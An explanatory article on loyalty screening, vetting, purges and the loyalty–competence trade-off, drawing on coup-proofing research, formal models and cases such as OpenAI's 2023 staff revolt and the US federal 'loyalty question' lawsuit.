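# Loyalty screening, vetting and purges as tools for neutralizing staff resistance

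## Why a leadership needs its staff, and how it can reduce that need

Loyalty screening, vetting and purges are ways for a leadership to change who works under it, usually before any open conflict. Governments use them on armies and civil services. Companies use milder forms of some of them when they hire, restrict access and dismiss employees. The subject matters for artificial intelligence because frontier AI developers, the organizations that train the most capable AI systems of their time, rely on employees who sometimes object to what their leaders want. Staff resistance means refusal, delay, leaking, striking or mass resignation by such employees. A leadership that expects resistance can argue with its staff, pay them more, frighten them or change who works for it.

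### Why orders need other people

Dictators depend on cooperation too, because somebody has to make the arrests, run the ministries and keep the power stations going. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, discusses this in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He notes that officers who had seized power in Ghana ended up handing it back to a more democratic government because so much of society was unhappy with their rule. Elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their own power similarly need a coalition, so they have to offer justifications that supporters can rally behind, which rules out the most brazen moves.

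Cooperation also depends on what each person expects others to do. Davidson draws here on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to end up on the winning side. A plotter may therefore call the top commanders together, announce that all of them have already agreed, and wait. If nobody objects, each officer takes the others' silence for support. This way, a tenth of an army can beat a majority that privately prefers the old government. The same logic can work against a leader, since people who stay quiet alone may resist once enough colleagues do. A person's threshold is the number of colleagues who must already be resisting before that person joins them.

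Forms of staff resistance differ in their risk to employees and their effect on the organization. Open refusal exposes the person who refuses. Delay is safer because slow work is hard to distinguish from difficult work. A leak brings in journalists or regulators and can end the leaker's career. A strike halts the work but leaves everyone in their jobs, while a mass resignation deprives the organization of its employees' skills, which may go to a competitor.

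Employees can sometimes get a result just by complaining. In May 2026 OpenAI staff pressed the company's global affairs chief about its links to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political fund that can raise and spend without limit) to which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million. That account comes from one employee who spoke to the newsletter Transformer for *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On June 1 OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, which distanced the company from the fund and described employees' donations as their own affair. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) treated the episode as a win for staff, but it was a modest one. They got a public statement, which reassured some of them.

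### The OpenAI revolt of November 2023

The best-known case of staff power at an AI company was much larger. On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later testified that the reason was a pattern of behavior involving his honesty and his resistance to board oversight, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed a letter against the decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They threatened to leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary, to be run by Altman and Greg Brockman, unless the board reinstated both men, appointed two new lead independent directors and then resigned,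 according to the text of the letter in Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023).

The board was at first willing to test whether the signers meant it, but gave way within days. Altman returned as chief executive under a new three-person board that did not include him. In a message that OpenAI published, he told staff that the company had not lost a single employee. The signers did not get everything they wanted. WRAL TechWire noted that Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who had fired Altman, stayed on the board.

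A leadership needs its staff largely because their skills are scarce. A venture capitalist writing in Brookings' *Researchers United* repeats one technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. He adds that the number has since grown, though not by much at the frontier, and that standout researchers were earning $5 million a year or more. The relevant doctorates take years, so a board that lost its researchers could not have hired replacements in time. The venture capitalist invests in AI companies and wants their staff to use the power this scarcity gives them, which is a reason to treat the figure of 100 as an impression.

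The signers also had an unusually good outside option, meaning what a person could earn or do if they left or if the leadership fell. Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, described other employers making approaches the same day, and Marc Benioff of Salesforce offered to match salaries. Fortune (2023) attributed the end of the crisis to the threat of a brain drain and Microsoft's guarantee. The staff did not win alone, though, because investors were pushing for the same outcome and some were exploring legal action against the board.

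The number of employees who would have left is much less certain than the 97% suggests. Elsewhere in the letter, signers wrote only that they "may choose to resign", according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. Employees were in the middle of a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) called the deal as good as dead without Altman. Business Insider later spoke to current and former staff. Many had little wish to work at Microsoft, according to the account of those interviews in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). In Wccftech's account, one former employee called the move a bluff and others had felt pressure to sign. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, voted to fire Altman but then signed the letter for his return. He testified in 2026 that he signed to keep the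 company from being destroyed.

Some signatures may have been cases of preference falsification, which means publicly stating an opinion one does not hold for fear of the consequences of stating the true one. Toner said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that quite a lot of people had bad things to say about a powerful person but feared what would happen if they did. In a LessWrong forum thread, *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, one commenter compared the letter to a loyalty document that people in communist Czechoslovakia were afraid not to sign, since anyone missing from a list of 747 is one of only 23 who did not sign. The commenters were outsiders and were guessing, but employees could feel this pressure without any conspiracy, as long as there was a fair chance that the boss would come back.

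In this case, the staff resisted the board, which had formal authority over the chief executive, on the chief executive's behalf. Staff who can withhold cooperation limit whoever gives the orders, whether that is a reckless leader or a board trying to restrain one. An executive who shapes the workforce may therefore gain protection from the board as well as obedience from the staff. The same thread quotes Altman saying in an interview that he still approved every hire at OpenAI. One participant concluded that he had won long before the board acted, by employing people who did not share the company's founding charter. That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, since many founders approve hires to keep standards up.

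### Four ways to change the odds

Before a conflict starts, a leader can influence who joins the organization, who has access to what matters, who stays and in which post, and how many people the work requires.

A leadership's control over who joins its staff begins with vetting, which means checking a person's background, contacts and conduct for security or political reasons, before or during employment. Most vetting checks for problems such as debts, false credentials or ties to a foreign intelligence service. Ideological vetting selects people for their political or moral opinions instead of for security risk or skill. Loyalty screening is any test, even a single well-chosen interview question, meant to predict whether a person will obey the leadership when they disagree with it.

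People can lose access to sensitive information without losing their jobs. A security clearance is an official decision that a person may have access to secret information, and the authority that grants it can withdraw it. Without access, an employee may have no sensitive work left to refuse and nothing left to leak. The usual justification for withdrawing access is insider threat, the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, sabotages or leaks. AI companies have good reason to worry about this risk, whatever their leaders intend.

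In a purge, the bluntest of these tools, the leadership removes people because it expects them to be disloyal, not because of poor work or misconduct. Leaders can get part of the same effect by transferring people, splitting up a team or giving it a new manager.

A leader can also reduce the need for staff, and AI may make this possible on a scale no earlier ruler had by doing the work that staff now do. Davidson is particularly concerned about AI systems with singular loyalty, which obey one person or small group above law and institutional rules. On a smaller scale, some researchers fear that their bargaining power will shrink as AI systems take over more of the work of building models, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

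Choosing staff for loyalty changes who works for the leadership, while pay, threats and persuasion change what existing staff gain by obeying, or what they believe. Incentives have to be kept up, and somebody else can outbid them, as Microsoft was ready to do in 2023. Choosing the staff has a longer-lasting effect but depends on predicting how people will behave in a future crisis. In practice the two methods overlap. Firing a critic also warns the remaining staff, and high pay also affects who joins. Axios reports, from an unnamed source, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried about recruits who come for the money and not the mission.

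### What research on coup-proofing covers

Political scientists have studied these methods mostly in dictatorships, as part of what they call coup-proofing, the measures rulers take to make it harder for their own officers and officials to overthrow them. The standard starting point is *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999), a study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria by an analyst at the RAND Corporation. Arab states saw 55 coup attempts between 1949 and 1980, half of them successful. Quinlivan wanted to explain how Saddam Hussein and Hafez al-Asad then held on to power for decades, despite military defeats.

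Quinlivan found five elements common to the regimes. They used family, ethnic and religious ties to fill the posts that matter most in a coup. They built a second army alongside the regular one, and several security agencies that watched the army and each other. They gave regular officers good technical training, and they funded all of these measures. Only the first element is a personnel method in itself, but the second army and the agencies also depend on selection, since neither protects a ruler unless the right people staff it.

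After the Baath Party took power in Iraq in 1968, it purged suspect officers and replaced them with party members, whom it quickly made regular officers. Saddam Hussein used party files that recorded each member's tribal connections to put trusted men in key positions and sideline those he doubted.

A leader can quickly run out of trusted people, however, as Quinlivan shows with figures from Syria. Asad's community, the Alawites, made up 12% of the population, or 120 in every 1,000 people. Men aged 20 to 39 were 11.4% of the population. If every Alawite man of that age had joined the security forces, there would have been about 13.7 of them for every 1,000 Syrians (120 × 0.114). Controlling a population in open conflict can take 20 per 1,000. Iraq reached the same limit during its war with Iran, when the Republican Guard grew from one brigade to 28. Saddam's home region could no longer fill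 it, so the regime recruited from many communities and valued skill highly. A leader who trusts only a small circle can fill a few sensitive posts from it, but probably not a whole research organization.

Technical training fits least well with the other coup-proofing measures, because skilled officers would seem more dangerous. Quinlivan argues that skilled officers understand what a coup requires, so they want more units on their side before they move. That takes more conspirators and more messages, which makes the plot more likely to be discovered. This argument is in tension with the loyalty–competence trade-off, the finding or assumption, studied in several formal models, that the ablest subordinates are also the riskiest for a leader to rely on. Quinlivan does agree that coup-proofing left Iraq and Syria with politicized armies that could not fight at their full strength.

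Later researchers have tested the idea with data from many countries, and they disagree about how well it works. Powell (2017) cites several studies in which coup-proofing makes coups less likely. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that it delays coups while the underlying risk stays high. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) argue that the right method depends on who the plotters are, since senior commanders and lower-ranking combat officers have different motives and opportunities. Ülgül and Demir think a government in Turkey needs several methods at once. Much of this work measures counterbalancing, the building of rival armed forces, so it is a weaker guide to screening and dismissal. There is also a selection problem, because the rulers who coup-proof most heavily tend to be those with the most reason to fear a coup.

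### How far a company resembles a regime

Some of the likeness is real. A frontier AI developer keeps secrets, and a few people hold knowledge that its leaders cannot do without. The leaders also fear defection, with good reason. Axios reports that Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic within a month in the summer of 2026.

The differences are at least as large. Neither a company nor its staff has an armed force to use against the other. An Iraqi officer who fell under suspicion could not take his brigade to a competitor, whereas a researcher can resign and soon start work at a rival. Both dismissed employees and employers can go to court. Apple, for example, is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates. A state project would fall somewhere in between, because it would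 have secrecy laws behind it and there might be no rival employer in the country doing the same work.

Letting staff quit freely makes the threat of mass resignation believable, but it also helps the leadership because dissenters leave one at a time, without anyone having to purge them. The Brookings essay notes that when people quit because they could not change their company's direction, others take their places.

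An AI company's leaders also need more than a coup plotter does from people outside their core of supporters. Quinlivan observes that an army threatens a ruler only by acting, while the security services can bring him down by doing nothing. AI researchers are in the position of the security services. Davidson's plotter can succeed with 10% of an army if the other 90% stand aside, but a company would make little progress if 90% of its researchers stood aside. Unless machines can do the researchers' work, the company's leaders need willing effort, which is hard to get from people who are merely afraid.

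### Security measure or silencing?

A rule that limits access to a model's weights protects them from theft, but a rule with the same wording can also keep critics from the evidence they need to support a complaint. Dismissals can be just as ambiguous. In October 2026 OpenAI fired safety researchers who had been involved in investigating a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company alleged a breach of trust, while the researchers said the firings would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that three former employees gave their account in a public letter and that OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a statement. Both sides could be right, since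 firing someone for a real breach can still make the remaining staff afraid to speak up.

Evidence about motive, timing and targets helps to separate the possibilities. Internal messages may show what managers wanted. A rule that managers already enforced before the dispute is less suspicious than one that appeared a week into it. It also matters whether managers gave the same treatment to people who did the same thing but held convenient opinions. None of this is conclusive, because a leak investigation naturally follows the dispute that produced the leak, and critics may break confidentiality more often than their colleagues because they have more reason to.

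The removal of officers in Iraq after 1968 is comparatively easy to identify as a purge. The Baath party replaced them with its own members, and Baathists summed up the policy with the saying "Who does not take our path stays at home with his wife." Company leaders seldom leave such clear evidence. When the grounds for a dismissal are in dispute, "disputed dismissal" is more accurate than "purge" until the motive is proven.

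## The trade-off between loyalty and competence

A leader who picks staff for loyalty often has to reject someone who would do the job better. Economists and political scientists have modelled this choice for about twenty years, mostly for dictators choosing ministers or generals. They disagree about why competent subordinates would be riskier. One prominent model implies that a sensible ruler always hires the most competent person available and controls them in some other way.

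### The choice in numbers

Suppose a leader values a hire at

V(1 − b) − Lb

where V is the value of the person's output, b is the chance that they refuse when it matters, and L is the leader's loss if they do. The following numbers are illustrative and come from no study. An able candidate would produce 100 and has a 20% chance of refusing. A loyal candidate would produce 60 and has a 2% chance of refusing. Their values to the leader are:

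- able: 100 × 0.8 − 0.2L = 80 − 0.2L
- loyal: 60 × 0.98 − 0.02L = 58.8 − 0.02L

If a refusal does the leader no harm beyond the lost work (L = 0), the able candidate is worth 21.2 more than the loyal one. Each extra unit of L lowers the able candidate's value by 0.2 and the loyal candidate's by 0.02, so the gap shrinks by 0.18 per unit. It closes when L reaches about 118 (21.2 / 0.18), and above that the leader prefers the loyal candidate.

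Small changes in the assumptions move this point a long way.

| Change to the example | Loss above which the leader prefers the loyal candidate |
|---|---|
| No change | 118 |
| Loyal candidate produces 80, not 60 | 9 |
| Able candidate produces 200, not 100 | 562 |
| Able candidate's chance of refusing is 10%, not 20% | 390 |
| Able candidate's chance of refusing is 40%, not 20% | 3 |
| Loyal candidate's chance of refusing is 10%, not 2% | 260 |

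The last row is about the quality of loyalty screening. If the screening is poor, the leader gives up 40 units of output for a candidate who is not much safer than the other.

L is the leader's own loss, which can be very different from the organization's. An employee who refuses to help hide a safety problem from the board may save the company a lot of money but get the chief executive fired. A leader in that position has reason to hire for loyalty even when the owners would want the opposite.

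The chance of refusal, b, also depends on the orders the leader plans to give. If nobody on the staff would object to them, b is close to zero for both candidates and the able one is clearly the better hire. L varies from post to post. When one researcher among hundreds refuses, a colleague can usually take over, but the person who controls access to the model's weights is harder to work around. By this arithmetic, the leader does better with loyal hires in a few sensitive posts and able ones nearly everywhere else, which is roughly the pattern Quinlivan found in Iraq and Syria.

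The formula treats each hire separately, so it omits a hire's effect on other staff, which matters a lot for resistance. Since each person's decision to join it depends on how many others have, a loyal hire who keeps working may also keep a few waverers working, and an able hire who walks out may take others along.

### Why able people might be less loyal

The example assumes that the able candidate is more likely to refuse. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, offers a reason in the first formal model of the trade-off in autocracies. A dictator facing an outside enemy chooses how competent an adviser, or vizier, to appoint. The adviser learns something about the strength of the dictator's position, then decides whether to stay loyal or help the enemy. Betraying a dictator who turns out to be secure is a disaster for the adviser, so treason is only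 attractive to someone who can tell when it will work. One of the two economists later summarized the argument in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), writing that competent people tend to notice the leader's weaknesses. He called the model a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is bad for precise forecasts.

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin 2026) presents a newer model in which the mechanism is easier to follow. A leader is vulnerable with probability q, but she does not know whether she is vulnerable now. She can choose a safe policy, which lowers her payoff, or a risky one, which does not lower it but removes her from power if she is vulnerable. Her adviser receives a signal about her position that is correct with probability θ, which ranges from 0.5 to 1, and then reports to her, truthfully or not. If he tells a vulnerable leader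 that she is safe, she picks the risky policy and falls. If she survives and finds out that he lied, he loses his wage. How much he would gain under a new regime depends on his sympathy for the opposition, which she cannot observe.

Some made-up numbers show why skill matters here. Say the leader is vulnerable 20% of the time and the adviser's signal indicates that she is vulnerable now. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the signal is right is

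qθ / (qθ + (1 − q)(1 − θ))

This comes to 83% for an excellent adviser with θ = 0.95, but only 27% for a weak one with θ = 0.6. If each needs better than even odds before risking his wage, the excellent adviser lies and the weak one tells the truth, even if both dislike the leader equally. In this model, the weak adviser is loyal because he does not trust his own judgment, not out of affection, and for the same reason his warnings are of little use to the leader.

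In the newer model, the problem can also get worse over time. Repression makes a challenge less likely but gives the leader more to fear if she loses power. She then cares more about loyalty, appoints weaker advisers and makes worse decisions. In the worked example, this is a rise in L. An executive who could be prosecuted after leaving office might reason the same way, though Egorov and Sonin write only about autocracies.

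*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) gives a different explanation, based on subordinates' outside options. In each period of the model, a dictator hires either a competent or an incompetent subordinate to do a job such as running the economy. The subordinate then chooses how loyal to be, which determines the dictator's chance of survival. The explanation depends on the assumption that someone who is out of work may later get a job from the next dictator. A competent person can be fairly confident of getting one. An incompetent person has much more to lose if the current dictator falls, and so works harder to prevent it.

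Dictators who care about economic results hire more competent subordinates and lose power sooner. Zakharov finds that dictators choose incompetent subordinates more often when they gain less from competence, and also when they are patient, because a loyal subordinate mainly helps by prolonging the dictator's rule, which is worth little to someone who cares only about this year. Long-lived dictatorships should therefore not have better economies than short-lived ones, even though their rulers had more time.

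*La Cordata* (Dessein and Garicano, 2025) models subordinates who can leave their leader. Two political teams compete for a prize that only the winner gets, and halfway through they receive news about who is ahead. Talented members have good jobs waiting elsewhere, so they quit when the news is bad, and their leader's campaign collapses. Less talented members stay because they have nowhere better to go. A leader may therefore choose them from the start, especially when outside jobs pay well and the early news is a good guide to the result. A leader can pay talented people to stay, but must offer them more than their outside option is worth, which is sometimes too expensive.

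Evidence from real governments supports the idea of a trade-off between loyalty and competence, but it doesn't show which mechanism is responsible. Dessein and Garicano cite research by Bai and Zhou on China's Cultural Revolution, in which Mao Zedong replaced able members of the Communist Party's Central Committee with mediocre ones. Education and high military rank both lowered a member's chance of keeping their seat. The pattern would look much the same whether Mao feared people who could judge when he was weak or people who would do well without him.

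Rulers also seem to want some ability in a deputy, rather than simply the least able person they can find. Scott Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* previews unfinished work with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja that models a deputy who can try to take the ruler's place. Rulers in this model generally pick someone of middling ability, who is useful but not too dangerous. Gehlbach's example is Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's right-hand man, who was less formidable than Trotsky. A ruler who doubts his own ability to win a fight may have no deputy at all, as Idi Amin did in Uganda. A very able ruler can safely have a very able deputy, as Gehlbach illustrates with Kemal Atatürk and İsmet İnönü. Similarly, a study of politicians by Besley and colleagues, cited by Dessein and Garicano, finds that more competent politicians choose more competent followers because they are less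 afraid of being replaced.

### Hiring the ablest and limiting their resources

*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues that a ruler might not have to choose between ability and safety if there were another way to keep an able subordinate in check. The title refers to the old problem that an army strong enough to protect the government is also strong enough to overthrow it.

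The players are a ruler and a general. The ruler chooses the general's competence (θ), the resources to give him (m) and the social group he comes from. Members of privileged groups get more out of the existing order. The general sees all this and decides whether to attempt a coup. Afterwards whoever is in charge has to face an outside threat of size T. What counts in every fight is competence multiplied by resources, θm, which can be called the general's strength. His chance of beating an opponent of size x is

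θm / (θm + x)

The ruler's own defenses have size 1. The general values ruling the country at 1 and his present position at b (a different b from the one in the worked example), and he loses c if he attempts a coup. If he stays loyal, he can expect b times his chance of defeating the outside threat. If he attempts a coup, he has to defeat both the ruler and the outside threat, so he can expect the product of those two chances, minus c.

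McMahon and Slantchev use b = 0.25, c = 0.30 and θ = 16 for their graphs. Against a threat of size 1, the ruler would ideally like an army of strength 3. A general with that army gets 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19 from loyalty and 0.75 × 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.26 from a coup, so he attempts one. The ruler anticipates this and limits the army to a strength of about 2.2, where a coup is no longer better for the general than loyalty. Against a threat of size 4, the ideal strength is 4. Loyalty is then worth 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 to the general and a coup 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.30 = 0.10. He stays loyal even with a bigger army because he would have to face the larger threat himself if he seized power.

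In this model, the ruler gains nothing by hiring a less competent general. A general half as competent needs twice the resources to reach the same strength, and once he has them he is just as dangerous. The ruler gives up nothing to get a more competent general, but she does give up the resources she provides him. She therefore does best to reach any given level of strength by hiring the most competent general and giving him fewer resources. She prefers generals from privileged groups, so she still selects for loyalty in a sense, but she doesn't sacrifice competence to get it.

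The dilemma returns when only the general knows how big the threat is. If the ruler expects a small threat, she gives the general a small army. He stays loyal, but the country is badly exposed if she is wrong. If she expects a large threat, she gives him a larger army, though still a bit smaller than she would like, and he uses it against her if the threat turns out to be small. She still hires the ablest general available. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that coups come from disagreement about the threat, not from competence.

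Much of McMahon and Slantchev's dispute with Egorov and Sonin is about what competence means. Egorov and Sonin define it as good judgment about the leader's position, while McMahon and Slantchev define it as the ability to win fights. McMahon and Slantchev object that an adviser's competence in the earlier model has no effect on whether the enemy wins, so the model understates the harm incompetence does. That seems fair, but their own result also depends on a generous assumption, that every social group contains equally able candidates. This is unlikely in a small group, and the Syrian figures in Quinlivan's study show how soon a ruler can run out of trusted people, able or not.

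*Protecting the State* (McMahon 2015) adds a reason why choosing officers for loyalty may do less harm than people expect. A ruler has to hold back officers she distrusts, but she can give reliable ones better weapons and more freedom to act, which may make up for the army's loss of talent. The evidence is a qualitative study of Iraqi forces in the Iran-Iraq War, which shows that the effect is possible but is weaker evidence of how common it is.

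A general in these models either attacks the ruler or fights for her. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds a third option, doing nothing while a popular uprising or a rebellion brings her down. A competent army can often survive a change of regime intact, since the new rulers need one too. It therefore has little reason to save the old ruler, even if it would never attempt a coup itself, and she gains little from a competent army that will not fight for her. Paine concludes that rulers put competence first only when the outside movement is so radical that it threatens everyone in the regime, including the officers.

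An outside threat can make able subordinates more loyal or leave them indifferent, depending on whether they would still face it after the leader's fall. A general who would inherit the war has reason to be careful, while one whom the winners would gladly employ can wait.

### Subordinates who care about the outcome

Civil servants rarely plan coups, and research on ordinary bureaucracies starts instead from disagreement about policy. Its basic result, the ally principle, is that other things being equal, a boss should delegate to the subordinate whose goals are closest to the boss's own.

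The usual model of this trade-off treats disagreement as distance. A boss wants a policy to land on a certain point, but random events that only an expert can foresee push it off course. If the boss decides alone, the average squared miss is the variance of those events, σ². An expert corrects for the events but aims for their own preferred point, a distance d from the boss's, so the squared miss is always d². Delegating is better when d² is smaller than σ². If σ² is 9, for example, the boss should accept an expert whose preferred point is less than 3 units away. Of two equally good experts, the boss should choose the closer one. The boss should also tolerate more disagreement in jobs that are harder for an outsider to understand.

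This takes the expert's knowledge as given, but people have to decide to acquire it. Sean Gailmard and John Patty modelled that decision in *Slackers and Zealots* (2007). Their bureaucrats can spend time learning about a policy area, and the knowledge is useful mainly in that job. Some of them, the zealots, care what the policy will be, while the slackers do not. The legislature pays everybody a civil-service salary and decides how much discretion to give them. Discretion rewards only people who care about policy, so the zealots study and stay while the slackers don't bother to learn. The legislature therefore gets experts with policy preferences of their own, and in this model neutral competence, meaning great skill combined with indifference to policy, cannot last. Secure jobs and control over an issue both help to produce expertise, since a zealot who might lose the job or the issue next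 year has less reason to study.

Employees who will carry out any order tend not to care much about the work, so they have less reason to become very good at it. The coup models miss this problem for leaders who want obedient staff. Under the ally principle, a leader can avoid it by hiring people who care about the work and agree with the leader. Dessein and Garicano make a similar point about ideological movements, whose members are less likely to leave after bad news, so a leader with a cause can take on more talented followers. But such people are loyal to the cause. They are the most reliable staff a leader can have while the leader keeps to it, and may be the first to refuse orders if the leader departs from it.

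### How well the assumptions fit an AI developer

Every general in McMahon and Slantchev's model would like to rule, but few AI researchers seem to want the chief executive's job. They are more likely to refuse, leak or leave, so they are more like Dessein and Garicano's quitters and Paine's passive officers than like a would-be dictator.

OpenAI's staff went to a lot of trouble to protect their chief executive in November 2023, which Zakharov's logic would not predict. His assumption about outside options seems at first to fit leading researchers very well, since most of them would do well if their chief executive fell. It implies that they should make little effort to protect the leader.

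The model can explain this if we consider what employees lose when the leader goes. Zakharov's competent subordinates are disloyal because they lose little. Many OpenAI employees stood to lose a great deal if the share sale collapsed, and Microsoft's offer would have kept them under Altman anyway. A leader can apparently offset good outside options by tying the staff's wealth to the leader's own survival, but only to a limited extent. Dessein and Garicano note that start-ups already use shares and options to keep talented employees, who may still quit once a profitable sale of the company looks unlikely. The letter is also weak evidence of how the same people would have responded to an order they thought was wrong, because bringing Altman back was in their interest.

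Rivalry between developers should make incompetence more damaging. If a company needs the best researchers to stay at the frontier, the able candidate will produce much more than the loyal one, and in the worked example doubling the able candidate's output raises the switching point from 118 to 562. Dessein and Garicano conclude nearly the opposite, that loyalty is worth more when two teams are evenly matched, because bad news can make talented people leave at the worst moment. In a lopsided contest both leaders hire for talent, because the one in front has little fear of people quitting and the one behind can only win if things go well anyway.

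Dessein and Garicano's result depends on the winner taking everything, which is not how the AI industry works now. Several developers earn money at once, and researchers at the third-place company are still very well paid. Some evidence from politics that they cite also goes against their result. Galasso and Nannicini found that parties send their more competent candidates to close races and give the safe seats to loyalists. For most research jobs, then, rivalry probably favors ability. The exceptions are jobs where a single departure would stop everything. In a version of their model where the whole project fails if any one member leaves, Dessein and Garicano find that leaders may give the critical tasks to less skilled loyalists, whereas the usual advice is to give those tasks to the best people.

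Rivalry is also unlikely to make the staff rally around their leader in the way that generals do during a serious war. If a competitor wins, it will probably want to hire them, so in Paine's terms they would survive the change of regime intact. A state project might be different, because its employees may believe that a foreign rival's victory would be a disaster for them and everyone they know. A leader who can persuade able people of that has less need to screen them for loyalty, and so has an incentive to exaggerate the danger.

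McMahon and Slantchev's remedy, to hire the most capable people and limit the resources they can use, carries over fairly well to AI companies. For researchers, those resources are computing power, access to model weights and knowledge of what colleagues are doing. A company can divide these up so that nobody has enough to do serious damage alone. But a researcher with too little computing power can take a job where there is more, an option that a general with a small army lacks. The information problem carries over too. Researchers usually know more than their executives about what a new model can do and how dangerous it is, so the people whose access executives want to limit are also the ones who could say how much access the work requires.

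Egorov and Sonin's mechanism applies here in a milder form. A researcher who understands the technology well can tell whether a safety test was adequate and whether a complaint to a regulator would stand up. A weaker colleague might have the same doubts but keep quiet for fear of being wrong. Hiring the weaker colleague reduces the risk of a damaging disclosure, but also the chance that someone warns the leader about a real fault.

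Gailmard and Patty's argument is weaker for AI developers than for government departments, because the job market rewards general skill in machine learning, which gives even staff who don't care about policy a good reason to acquire it. The argument is stronger for knowledge that is useful only inside one company, such as the quirks of its own systems, and perhaps for safety work that other employers would not pay much for. In those areas, a leadership that selects indifferent staff may find that nobody has learned what it needs to know.

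The size of the trade-off also depends on technology. If AI systems can do most of the work, a loyal employee of average ability may produce nearly as much as a brilliant one. In the worked example, raising the loyal candidate's output from 60 to 80 lowers the switching point from 118 to 9.

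## Testing staff for loyalty: hiring questions, oaths, polygraphs and monitoring

A leader who wants to trade some ability for loyalty must be able to recognize it. In the worked example, poor screening more than doubled the loss needed to justify hiring for loyalty. Leaders have tried questions, oaths, recommendations from trusted friends, lie detectors and, more recently, software that reads staff messages.

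### Essay questions and interviews

The cheapest way to test loyalty is to ask job applicants about it, on a form or in an interview. A manager judges the answer and either offers the job or rejects the applicant. The US government recently tried this on a very large scale.

In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a new federal hiring plan. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued the plan in May, requiring four short essay questions in postings for most career civil service jobs. One question required applicants to pick one or two of the president's executive orders or policy initiatives that mattered to them and explain how they would help carry them out, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Unions Sue Over ‘Loyalty Question’ in Trump Hiring* (2025).

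In June 2025 guidance, OPM told agencies to treat the answers like a cover letter and not to score them, use them as an ideological litmus test or reject anyone for leaving them blank. Bloomberg Law's *Federal Hiring Office Walks Back Essay Questions for New Hires* (2025) treated this as a retreat after early criticism. OPM also defended the questions as much like those any employer asks, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Federal Job Seekers Will Be Quizzed on Trump’s Executive Orders*. That is reasonable for jobs that involve policy, because an elected government needs officials who will carry out its program. A company would also wonder about an applicant who could not say how they would help with its plans.

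But the question also appeared in postings for jobs that have little to do with policy. The unions that later sued cited those for a meat cutter at the Department of Defense and a laundry worker at the Department of Veterans Affairs, as Axios' *White House sued over its "loyalist" hiring policy* (2025) reported. Under OPM's *Guidance on Agency Leadership Involvement in Implementing the Merit Hiring Plan*, the answers went into the package that senior officials reviewed before approving a job offer, so an unscored or blank essay could still count against an applicant.

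Three unions sued in November 2025, alleging that the plan made federal employment depend on political loyalty. After seven months without a ruling, they asked an appeals court to order the judge to issue one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Worker Unions Ask Court to Force Loyalty Question Ruling* (2026). Meanwhile, OPM (2026) told agencies that they had to include the questions in most white-collar job postings, although applicants could still decline to answer.

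On September 11, 2026, Judge George O'Toole in Boston blocked the question. He found that the unions would probably succeed in showing that the government has no legitimate interest in asking applicants for career jobs about their political beliefs (Raymond, 2026, *US judge blocks Trump administration’s ‘loyalty’ question for job applicants*). More than 70,000 postings had carried the question, according to a statement from Protect Democracy, one of the groups representing the unions (Santizo, 2026, *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration’s Unlawful Loyalty Question for Federal Job Applicants*). The order is not a final judgment and lasts while the lawsuit continues. It did little for people who had already applied, because O'Toole found that he could not stop agencies from considering answers they already had (Wagner, 2026, *Judge halts ‘favorite EO’ question on federal job applications*).

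The question is easy to beat as a test of loyalty, because anyone can look up an executive order and write 200 enthusiastic words about it. Applicants had to certify that they had not used AI, but an agency can hardly check this. A blank answer is just as hard to interpret, since it could come from an opponent of the president, someone who thinks civil servants should stay neutral, or someone in a hurry. The case against the question rests on its wording and on who read the answers, without proof that any manager chose a candidate because of an answer.

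A company might ask candidates what they would do if it released a model they thought was unsafe. The company could have a good reason for asking, such as wanting people who will raise the problem internally before going to the press. An interviewer can at least ask follow-up questions, but candidates will try to guess the preferred answer, and those who guess well will not necessarily obey.

### The University of California oath

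A loyalty oath is a statement that employees must sign to keep their jobs. As many as one in five American employees had to take one in the 1950s, according to UC Irvine School of Humanities' *Sworn Obey California Loyalty Oath Crisis and Academic Freedom*. The University of California's oath is a useful case because much is known about the people who refused it.

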